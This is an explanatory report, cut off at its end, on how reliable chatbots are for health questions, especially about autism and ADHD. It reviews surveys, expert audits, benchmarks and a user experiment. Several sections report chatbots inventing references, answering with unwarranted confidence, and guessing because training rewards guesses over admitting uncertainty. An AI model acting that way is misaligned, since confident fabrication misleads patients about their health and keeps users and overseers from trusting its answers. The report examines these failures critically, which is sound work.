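# Chatbots as Sources of Health Information: How Reliable They Are and How to Check Them, with Attention to Autism and ADHD

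## Why people ask chatbots about health, and why autism and ADHD are hard cases

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude let people converse with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Their makers built them for general use, and many people now ask them about health, such as what a symptom might mean, how to read a lab result, or whether two medicines are safe to take together. Some of these questions concern autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), two conditions that begin in early life and that clinicians identify from behaviour and personal history. Most of those asking are lay users, people without clinical training who ask for themselves or for someone they care for. How far they can rely on the answer depends partly on the chatbot and partly on the kind of question.

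### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. After the words "a common medicine for ADHD is", the training text makes "methylphenidate" far more probable than "ibuprofen", so the model completes the sentence correctly. The program does not consult a store of established facts during this process. What it learned in training is stored in billions of numerical weights, which stay fixed once training ends, so they cannot reflect a guideline revised after that.

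Developers then train the model further on rated answers, which makes it more likely to produce the kind that score well. Much of a modern chatbot's orderly, considerate tone comes from this stage, as does some of its accuracy, although a rater who is unsure of the facts can still reward an answer for being clear and confident. Many current models also write out lengthy intermediate working before the visible reply. This helps with problems that take several steps, but the working, like the reply, consists of predicted tokens.

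When a chatbot searches the web, the model generates a query, a search engine returns pages, and the product adds passages from those pages to the user's question. The model then continues from all of that text, usually with links attached. Search can fix stale information, but the model still composes the answer, so it is not a quotation from the pages. The model can draw on a poor page, blend two pages that disagree, or attach a link to a claim that the linked page does not contain. Many products search automatically for only some questions, so the user may not notice whether an answer came from the trained model alone.

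Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy in either mode. A person who talks easily about dopamine has probably read about it, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Every sentence in its training text is an example of grammar and tone, while a particular medical fact may appear there only a handful of times, or alongside many confident statements of the opposite. Researchers call a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination, and its wording may be no different from that of the true statements around it. How often health answers go wrong has to be measured, and the rates vary widely with the model and the question.

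### Who asks, and why

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026 (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). It found that 34% ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes, and nearly all of these users do so for more than one. A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms.

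Those shares look modest partly because only 51% of adults use chatbots at all. Half of chatbot users turn to them to work out symptoms, according to the question-by-question results from Pew Research Center (2026).

| Purpose | All US adults | Chatbot users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting health information quickly | 28% | 55% |
| Working out what is causing symptoms | 25% | 50% |
| Getting information about treatments | 22% | 44% |
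| Getting information at little or no cost | 22% | 43% |
| Learning more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% | 42% |
| Understanding lab results | 20% | 39% |
| Asking about something uncomfortable to discuss | 18% | 35% |
| Deciding whether to see a doctor | 15% | 29% |

The survey's margin of error is 1.8 percentage points for the full sample. Its wording ("do you ever use") groups people who asked once with people who ask every day, so the figures show how many people use chatbots, but not how often.

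Among people who use chatbots for health information, about 47% call it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and only 5% not too or not at all helpful. These ratings measure satisfaction, and a user who received a wrong answer and never found out would have no reason to give a low rating. Other surveys address whether people check what they read.

Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. It rises with education and also with income, from 28% of lower-income adults to 48% of upper-income adults. Kikuchi and colleagues note that these patterns resemble those for chatbot use in general, so they may reflect who has taken up the technology more than who needs medical help.

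KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for this purpose in the past year. KFF, a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. Medical Economics (2026) reported that speed was again the leading reason, given by 65% of users. But 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was that they had no regular physician or couldn't get an appointment, and 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 said cost was a major reason. Poorer Americans use chatbots for health less often than richer ones, but a substantial minority of those who do are making up for care they cannot easily get.

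Many other people use a chatbot as well as seeing a doctor. West Health (2026), a group of US nonprofits that runs health surveys with the pollster Gallup, surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. One in four had used AI for health information or advice, and more than half of recent users turned to it before or after seeing a doctor. The Associated Press story on that poll, which PBS (2026) carried, described a 42-year-old Texan on weight-loss injections who asks ChatGPT about her symptoms and does not call her doctor. Using a chatbot alongside a doctor and using one instead of a doctor are both common enough to matter, but the risks differ because someone with an upcoming appointment will also get a doctor's opinion.

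### What autism and ADHD are

Autism and ADHD are neurodevelopmental conditions. Autism is marked by differences in social communication and by restricted or repetitive behaviour, and ADHD by persistent inattention, hyperactivity or impulsivity that impairs daily life. The British Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) describes both as strongly influenced by genes and present from early life. Some people with either condition live full lives with the right adjustments, while others need a high level of support throughout their lives.

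No blood test, brain scan or genetic test can diagnose autism or ADHD. Clinicians instead use written criteria, such as those in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. For ADHD, a child must show at least six of nine listed signs of inattention, or six of nine of hyperactivity and impulsivity; from age 17 the threshold is five. The signs must have lasted six months, appear in at least two settings, such as home and school, and interfere with functioning. Several must have been present before age 12, and the signs must not be better explained by another mental disorder. For autism, the manual requires difficulties in all three of its areas of social communication and at least two of four types of restricted or repetitive behaviour, with signs from early development and significant impairment.

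Many of the individual signs of autism and ADHD are ordinary. Most people lose their keys, and plenty dislike small talk. The review notes that traits such as inattention and social difficulty occur to varying degrees across the whole population, and that having some of them is different from having the condition. Diagnosis depends on how severe and persistent the traits are and how they affect a person's functioning. The two conditions also overlap, and many autistic people have both. A child who ignores an instruction may not have been paying attention, or may have taken it literally. Anxiety, depression and poor sleep can all cause trouble concentrating in someone who has neither condition.

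Assessing someone for autism or ADHD takes evidence from more than one person. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Improving ADHD and autism services* (2026) describes a complaint about an assessment that gathered too little. A young woman, "Miss T", had an NHS-funded online autism assessment that lasted about 50 minutes. The assessor did not use a recognised structured tool, explore masking (hiding autistic traits in company, often by copying other people) or properly consider what her parents had reported. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the NHS in England, ruled that this fell short of national guidance. A typed conversation with a chatbot usually has the same gaps, and also lacks a trained observer.

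Waits for a proper assessment are long. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends that an autism assessment start within 13 weeks of referral. NHS England's *Autism Statistics, July 2025 to June 2026* (2026) counted 310,794 people with an open referral for suspected autism in May 2026 and 294,792 in June. The total fell only because one provider, with 22,900 open referrals in May, missed the June deadline. If its list had stayed the same, the June total would have been about 317,700. The National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times* (2026) reports that around nine in ten of those waiting had passed the 13-week mark, and that the average wait reached three years in some areas. For ADHD, the interim report of the government's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) puts the number of children and young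 people waiting for assessment at around 21,000 in April 2019 and around 270,000 in December 2025.

People on these waiting lists have an obvious reason to ask a chatbot while they wait. KFF's figures on people who could not get an appointment make it plausible that they do, but this is an inference, because the American polls asked about health in general and the waiting lists are English.

### Why a wrong answer is harder to notice

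If a chatbot gives ten times the correct dose of a common medicine, a user can catch the error by checking the packet or leaflet, or by asking a pharmacist. People do miss dosing errors, sometimes with terrible results, but checking takes only a minute.

Suppose a user describes years of missed deadlines and half-finished projects, and the chatbot replies that this strongly suggests ADHD. The reply fits because it is based on the user's own description, and a user who looks up the signs of ADHD will find missed deadlines among them. But the trouble may have begun at 30 with a bout of depression, which would not come up unless the user mentioned it or the chatbot asked. Only an assessment can really test the answer, and that may be years away. By then, the user may have reinterpreted much of their past on the assumption that they have ADHD.

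A chatbot's plausible reply about ADHD can easily mislead, because the chance that it is right depends on how common ADHD is among the people asking. The interim report of the English review cites NICE's estimate that 2% to 3% of adults have ADHD. In a group of 10,000 adults, 250 of whom have ADHD, a chatbot that correctly flagged 90% of those with the condition and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would flag 225 people who have it and 975 who do not. Fewer than one in five of those flagged would have ADHD. People who ask are likelier than average to have it, and if the true share among them were 30%, the same chatbot would be right about nearly four in five of the people it flagged. These error rates are invented for illustration, but a real chatbot has no reliable way to determine which group it is dealing with.

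Automatic scepticism would also be a mistake. King's College London's *ADHD may be under-diagnosed in adults across England* (2026) describes research in which 1.19% of England's population had an ADHD diagnosis in their family doctors' records, with rates notably below international prevalence estimates at every age. Many people who suspect they have ADHD are right, and a chatbot that dismisses them could keep them from getting treatment that works. But according to the final report of the Department of Health and Social Care review, an inaccurate diagnosis can lead someone to the wrong treatment and hide the actual cause of their difficulties. A mistaken self-diagnosis could plausibly do the same.

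Even specialists' diagnoses are not a perfectly firm standard. The share of people referred for an autism assessment who then receive a diagnosis varies significantly across England, and the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman saw cases in which one NHS organisation refused to accept another provider's diagnosis. Some of the variation in diagnosis rates will reflect differences in who gets referred, but some probably reflects differences in specialists' judgement, which gives lay users a less firm standard for checking a chatbot's answer.

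### Four kinds of question

Some questions about autism and ADHD are harder than others. A question about an ADHD medicine can be as easy to check as a question about any other medicine. It helps to separate four kinds of question, because a good answer means something different for each.

| Kind | Example | What a user can hold the answer against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | Does autism run in families? | Guidelines, health-service websites, research reviews |
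| Treatment | What are the side effects of methylphenidate? | Guidelines, the medicine's leaflet, a pharmacist or prescriber |
| "Do I have it?" | I never finish anything. Is this ADHD? | A full clinical assessment |
| Everyday advice | How can I make haircuts bearable for my autistic son? | Some research, people who know the child, and the next haircut |

General facts and treatment have published standards, so an expert can mark an answer right or wrong, at least where the evidence is settled. "Do I have it?" also covers a parent asking about a child. A chatbot can explain the criteria, ask about childhood and other possible causes, and describe how to get assessed, but the conversation can't support a confident yes or no. Everyday advice seldom has one correct answer. A suggestion about haircuts may be sound in general but useless for a boy who cannot stand the noise of clippers, and his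 parents will soon find that out.

A single conversation can include several of these kinds of question. A woman might begin by asking how ADHD differs in women, recognise herself in the reply, ask whether she has it, and finish by asking which medicine works best. Her last question is about treatment and has a good published answer, but that answer applies to her only if she has ADHD.

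## How often the answers themselves are wrong

Researchers have tested chatbots' answers on general facts and treatments many times, mostly through audits, in which experts grade chatbots' answers to a fixed set of questions. Graders have found fault with almost none of the answers in some audits and about half in others. The results vary partly because the models differ and partly because researchers set up the tests differently.

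### How an audit arrives at its figure

An audit's result can depend heavily on how the researchers choose their questions. They can collect questions that patients have asked, write their own, or turn common myths into questions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven vaccine myths, and all three models consistently rejected them. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, five chatbots answered 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets, and graders found potentially harmful content from all five. Health bodies have rebutted the vaccine myths so often that the models' training text probably contains the right answer many times over. Diet advice depends more on who is asking, and a reply that suits a healthy adult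 may be dangerous for someone who is pregnant.

The researchers then choose how to word each question, how many times to ask it, whether the chatbot may search the web, and whether to use a free or a paid version. "Does vitamin C cure cancer?" has one right answer, but "Which supplements help to cure cancer?" calls for a list in which any item can be wrong. The second question also assumes that some supplements help to cure cancer.

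The error rate also depends on what counts as a fault. A false statement clearly counts. A misleading answer, one that mixes true and false statements or omits something so that a reader could draw a wrong conclusion, is harder to define. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, an audit of 44 answers about a wrist injury, graders found at least one inaccurate or misleading statement in eight answers (18%) but judged none potentially harmful. A newspaper could accurately report the rate as 18% or zero, depending on whether it counted all inaccurate or misleading answers or only potentially harmful ones.

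Careful audits use several graders and report how closely they agreed. With only one grader per answer, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the chatbot's mistakes or the grader's strictness. For *Dr. Google to Dr. ChatGPT*, three investigators separately scored texts about appendicitis from ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bard and Claude-2, without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. Their agreement ranged from 0.72 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement.

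A chatbot's error rate is also easier to interpret next to a human one, since graders can find errors in experts' answers too. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, experts and chatbots answered questions about weight-loss surgery. Graders marked 17.3% of the experts' answers incorrect, compared with 5.4% of the chatbots'. They found no incorrect answers from ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, both long since replaced.

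### The audit in which half the answers were problematic

The best-known recent figure comes from an audit that Tiller and colleagues published in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok 50 questions each, with ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all fields in which misinformation is common. Two experts in each field rated the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

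The experts graded the answers against criteria the team had set in advance. According to the journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance. The experts also looked for false balance, where a chatbot gives an unscientific claim the same weight as a well-supported one.

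Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly). The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. On a standardised score where lower is better, CIDRAP lists –2.57 for vaccines, –2.12 for cancer, +1.25 for stem cells, +3.74 for athletic performance and +4.35 for nutrition. People with something to sell publish a lot about athletic performance and nutrition, which may partly explain why the chatbots did worst on them.

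The chatbots did worse on open-ended prompts, which produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers but only 51 of the 126 non-problematic ones. If the team used equal numbers of open and closed prompts, about 32% of answers to open prompts were highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed ones. An audit that used only yes-or-no questions would have made the same chatbots look far more reliable.

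Overall quality did not differ significantly between the five chatbots, although Gemini gave the fewest highly problematic answers and Grok gave more than chance would predict. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would leave only 20 such answers among the other four chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with the finding of no significant difference. The 29 more likely includes Grok's somewhat problematic answers as well.

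Almost all the answers were confidently worded, with few caveats. Meta AI declined two of the 250 questions, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, and there were no other refusals. When the researchers asked for scientific references, the median completeness score was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list, partly because the chatbots invented citations.

The answers were also hard to read. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* reports that the team rated them at the level of a second- to fourth-year US college student, using the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word. A lay user can misread such an answer even when every statement in it is true.

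Tiller and colleagues wrote their prompts to push the models towards bad advice. Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this adversarial framework was meant to put "strain" on the models. The team accepts that this approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are, so the 50% figure does not estimate how often a chatbot errs on ordinary questions, such as how long a cold lasts.

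The leading prompts only partly excuse the chatbots' errors, because they imitated questions and myths that circulate online, and people who have read a myth do ask loaded questions. Suppose one in ten health questions is loaded and half of the answers to those are problematic, as in the audit, while 5% of the answers to other questions are. Then 9.5% of all answers would be problematic, and loaded questions would account for more than half of them. The one in ten and the 5% are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real share of loaded questions. Leading prompts also do little to excuse invented references.

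### Where the "24% inaccurate" figure comes from

In October 2026, the medical blogger Yesil reported in *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* that consumer chatbots fail to answer basic health questions accurately nearly 24% of the time. The figure comes from *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) and is based on a test from autumn 2024.

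The researchers ran a week-long competition at a US university. Thirty-four students and staff put real or imagined health concerns to a chatbot of their choice and submitted 212 answers. Of these, 140 came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, 40 from ChatGPT-3.5, 26 from GPT-4o and six from Llama3-8b. Nine physicians divided the answers among themselves and rated each for validity from 0 to 5.

The researchers called an answer accurate if it scored 3 or more on a scale where 3 meant "average", and 76.2% of answers did. Only 56% scored 4 or 5, so 44% would have failed a cutoff of 4. Only one physician rated each answer, so we don't know how often a second would have disagreed.

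The physicians rated harm separately, and 32.7% of the answers scored 3 (average) or higher for harm, compared with 23.8% that counted as inaccurate. At least 8.9% of the answers were therefore accurate by the study's rule but still rated average or worse for harm. Prize money may partly explain this. The organisers paid $1,000 for the best entry and another $1,000 to the participant whose submissions had the highest harm ratings, which gave some people a reason to look for dangerous replies.

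The overall accuracy also depends on the mix of models. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied two thirds of the answers and was accurate 73.6% of the time, while GPT-4o was accurate 84.6% of the time. GPT-4o gave only 26 answers, 22 of them accurate, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 94%. Penn State's press release, *Calling Doctor GPT*, describes the error rate as roughly double that of human physicians. No physicians answered the competition's questions, so that comparison must rest on figures from elsewhere.

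### What an answer leaves out

Omissions are harder for a user to notice than false statements, which may contradict something the user reads later. If a chatbot correctly describes what a medicine does but leaves out a dangerous interaction with another one, the patient has no reason to look for it. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* and show how unstable any count of omissions is.

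The researchers used two collections of answers to patients' questions. The first had 540 answers on young adults' mental health and on pregnancy, and clinicians had noted every omission and how much harm it could do. Not counting mild omissions, 34% of these answers were incomplete. The second collection came from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built with physicians. Here an answer passed if it covered three quarters of the points on a physician's list, and 77% failed, although the dataset presents these answers as ideal. The two collections differ in both their questions and their rules for judging completeness, and changing either cut-off would change the percentage.

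DeLucia and colleagues then tested whether Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B or GPT-5 Mini could do the grading. Laboratories increasingly want language models to do this because physicians are slow and expensive. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the best model would score the complete one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the first collection, no model did better than 56%.

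When a model acting as judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer about pregnancy, the clinician's reason was that it lacked a warning against lifting weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model's was that it did not mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

The study compares models with clinicians, so it doesn't measure how often two clinicians would disagree. But its results are a reason to be careful with any error rate from an AI judge that had no physician's list to work from.

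### The same question, asked again

Tiller's team and Mingole's team each graded one chatbot answer per question. Because chatbots choose their words with some randomness, asking the same question again might have produced an answer with a different grade. Researchers use the term "reproducibility" for the share of questions that get the same substantive answer when asked again.

*Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), published in September, used 50 questions that patients had typed into an online consultation service. In April 2026, the researchers tested two models: GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's default, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, which paying subscribers could use. They asked each model every question three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API, which lets software send questions directly to a model. Most evaluations use the API because copying answers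 out of a chat window by hand takes so long.

For every pair of answers, the researchers divided the number of clinical points in both by the number in either. A clinical point was a diagnosis, test, treatment or referral that the patient had not already mentioned. Between ChatGPT answers, the overlap averaged 0.65 for GPT-5.3 and 0.59 for GPT-5.4. At those rates, two answers that each raised seven points would share about five. The levels of care named, from self-care up to calling an ambulance, overlapped by 0.70 and 0.75 respectively, so asking again will sometimes bring up the emergency department when the first answer did not.

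Pu and colleagues did not grade any answer as right or wrong, and two good answers can recommend different tests. In the BMJ Open audit, each chatbot had one attempt at each of ten questions per field, so some of the difference between two chatbots' results may be luck.

The clinical content of the answers differed only slightly between ChatGPT and the API. Their style differed more, and in opposite directions for the two models. GPT-5.3's answers included a request for more information 76% of the time in ChatGPT and 54% through the API, while GPT-5.4's did so 52% and 77% of the time. An audit through the API can therefore give a wrong estimate of how often ordinary users get a useful follow-up question.

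In August 2026, the team also tried Health in ChatGPT, a version for health questions. It switched on for only 42 of the 50 questions. The other eight were all about someone else's health, as a parent's questions about a child would be.

### Invented, outdated or too simple

Besides omissions, graders often find three kinds of fault. The most notorious is made-up information, which is easiest to prove in references. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18% and 50% of its references, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

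Outdated advice is harder to spot because it was once correct. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that a system without a revised guideline will present the old version as confidently as settled knowledge. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Without a web search, it would miss any changes health bodies made to their advice in June.

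The remaining fault is a missing caveat, when an answer leaves out the circumstances in which a statement holds. DeVerna and colleagues describe how a chatbot's summary can reduce qualified guidance to a simple claim. A second study in The Philadelphia Inquirer's report found a similar problem in diagnosis, where clinicians keep several possibilities open and narrow them down, but language models "collapse prematurely into single answers."

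DeVerna and colleagues open with the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride, a component of table salt, out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, but not in food. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they could not establish whether ChatGPT failed to mention this or the man missed it.

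### Why models guess

Whether a model says "I don't know" when it lacks a fact depends largely on how its developers score answers during training. Suppose a right answer gets one point and anything else gets zero. A model with a 30% chance of being right then averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know." Guessing scores better on average however unlikely the guess is to be correct, so training reinforces it.

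If each wrong answer loses a point, the same guess, with a 30% chance of being right, earns an average of 0.3 minus 0.7, or –0.4, so the model scores better by not answering. With this one-point penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a nine-point penalty, the chance must be above 90%, which is closer to what most people would want from advice about a medicine.

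In November 2025, the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers. The best models at launch scored barely above zero on a scale from –100 to 100. By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 on a harder version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. In the October results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, both at high effort.

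The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model with that rate answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would get 24 wrong and decline to answer the other 16. A model with a rate of 4% and the same number of correct answers would get one or two wrong.

A model that gives more correct answers can also give more wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's October results, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so 22% of its answers must have been wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon work out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. Its users would get fewer correct answers but far fewer wrong ones, which looks preferable for health questions.

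The benchmark covers six subjects, including health, law, business and software, so none of these percentages is an error rate for health advice. Its questions are also harder than most people's, because version 1.1 dropped those that had become too easy. The results do show that current models differ greatly in how readily they guess, and that developers can change this quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is hard to compare with that 51% because the questions changed in October, so it does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's newer model guesses more readily.

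### How current models score on health

The most widely used test for health alone is HealthBench. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, who helped create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A criterion might be that the reply tells the user to call an ambulance. GPT-4.1, also made by OpenAI, checks each reply against the criteria, which is easier than spotting omissions unaided.

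OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came out with the model in September, has these scores out of 100:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (the most difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that several doctors agreed on) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
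| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

A reply loses points for everything on the doctors' list that it leaves out, and a short, correct reply can leave out a lot, so a score of 58.3 does not mean that four answers in ten were wrong. All three models score above 95 on the criteria that several doctors agreed on. The wide gap between the first and third rows suggests that many of the lost points are for material on which doctors themselves might differ.

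Long replies meet more criteria, so OpenAI adjusts for length. It deducts points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies. GPT-5.5's replies on the Professional test averaged 3,818 characters, which lowered its score by more than five points. OpenAI also thinks the original HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling", where the differences between top models reflect quirks of the grading more than quality. On September 22, OpenAI had to correct Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the first run.

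OpenAI has also compared its models with doctors. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians, who reviewed 3,500 replies in all, rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above the doctors' and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. This is the strongest evidence that a current chatbot can give very good answers, and the model was free to all ChatGPT users. However, OpenAI was testing its own model, and the panel judged written replies. Tests in which people use a chatbot to decide what to do have often had worse results.

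OpenAI also reported that the share of health replies with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not publish the rate itself, so users can't tell how common flagged problems still are. A 71% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

AI companies often test a model at settings that most people never use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* explains that the company runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that covers the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Someone asking ChatGPT a quick question is probably getting the faster version, which does less reasoning. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra was also measured at maximum effort, so the rate at everyday settings may be higher or lower.

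### Old tests, newer models

Tiller's results came out fourteen months after the tests. The Penn State test is from autumn 2024, the paper from June 2025 and the conference presentation from June 2026, so the figure was about two years old when Yesil presented it as current in a blog post. Pu and colleagues published faster, within five months of collecting their first answers, but by August GPT-5.4 was already gone from ChatGPT. GPT-6 Astra had a successor within three months.

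Some of the delay comes from doing the research properly, since experts must grade hundreds of answers and journals must find reviewers. Because of the delay, a new headline about chatbot errors usually describes models that most people no longer use. The date of testing matters more than the date of publication, but journalists often give only the publication date.

An old error rate is probably too high for the best current models, given how far OpenAI's scores and Artificial Analysis's results have moved since 2025, but it is unclear by how much. Scaling the 49.6% from February 2025 by the rise in a HealthBench score wouldn't work, because the two tests use different questions and count different faults. Finding out would require giving the same 250 prompts to current models and using the same kind of graders.

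Recently released chatbots can also give wrong answers. In the audit of answers about wrist injuries, graders found at least one inaccurate or misleading statement in four of the eleven answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none in the eleven from ChatGPT 5.5.

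## Why good models still give people poor guidance

In an audit, researchers choose and word the questions, but people with a health problem must do this themselves. They decide which symptoms to mention, read a reply that may name several possible causes, and then choose whether to stay in bed or go to hospital. They can therefore end up with the wrong answer even when the model can produce the right one.

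### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario.

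Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers) or a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS website. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old.

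The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

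People who used chatbots were worse at naming conditions than people who didn't, but chatbots made no measurable difference to the decision that matters most, whether and where to get care. Bean and colleagues' conclusion, in a summary for the public, that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement therefore holds only for naming conditions.

The conversations show where the accuracy went.

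| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | A relevant condition came up in conversation with a participant | Picked the right action when given the full scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points below what the models achieved when given the full scenario. At least another 34 points were lost because participants left the right condition out of their final answers, even though it had appeared on the screen. These omissions account for more than half of the total loss.

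### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, some because the model asked. One person given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three can point towards gallstones. Patients often don't know which details matter, so doctors ask many questions.

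The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). A model gave one British participant part of a US phone number and recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line.

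Even when a model suggested the right condition, it usually suggested others too. Conversations contained an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. They would have done almost as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Listing several possibilities may be honest when the symptoms are ambiguous, but a lay user also needs to know how to tell them apart.

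Some participants seem to have relied on the chatbot's tone. One explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident." A chatbot's confidence is almost useless for judging whether its advice is right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) required each chatbot to state its confidence alongside its advice, and 95.6% of the ratings were high. Confidence was high in all 23 cases of emergency under-triage, where a chatbot treated an emergency as less urgent than it was.

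Several participants in the Oxford experiment asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little opportunity to mention anything else. Others coped well. For example, when Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, one participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

### Two people with the same headache

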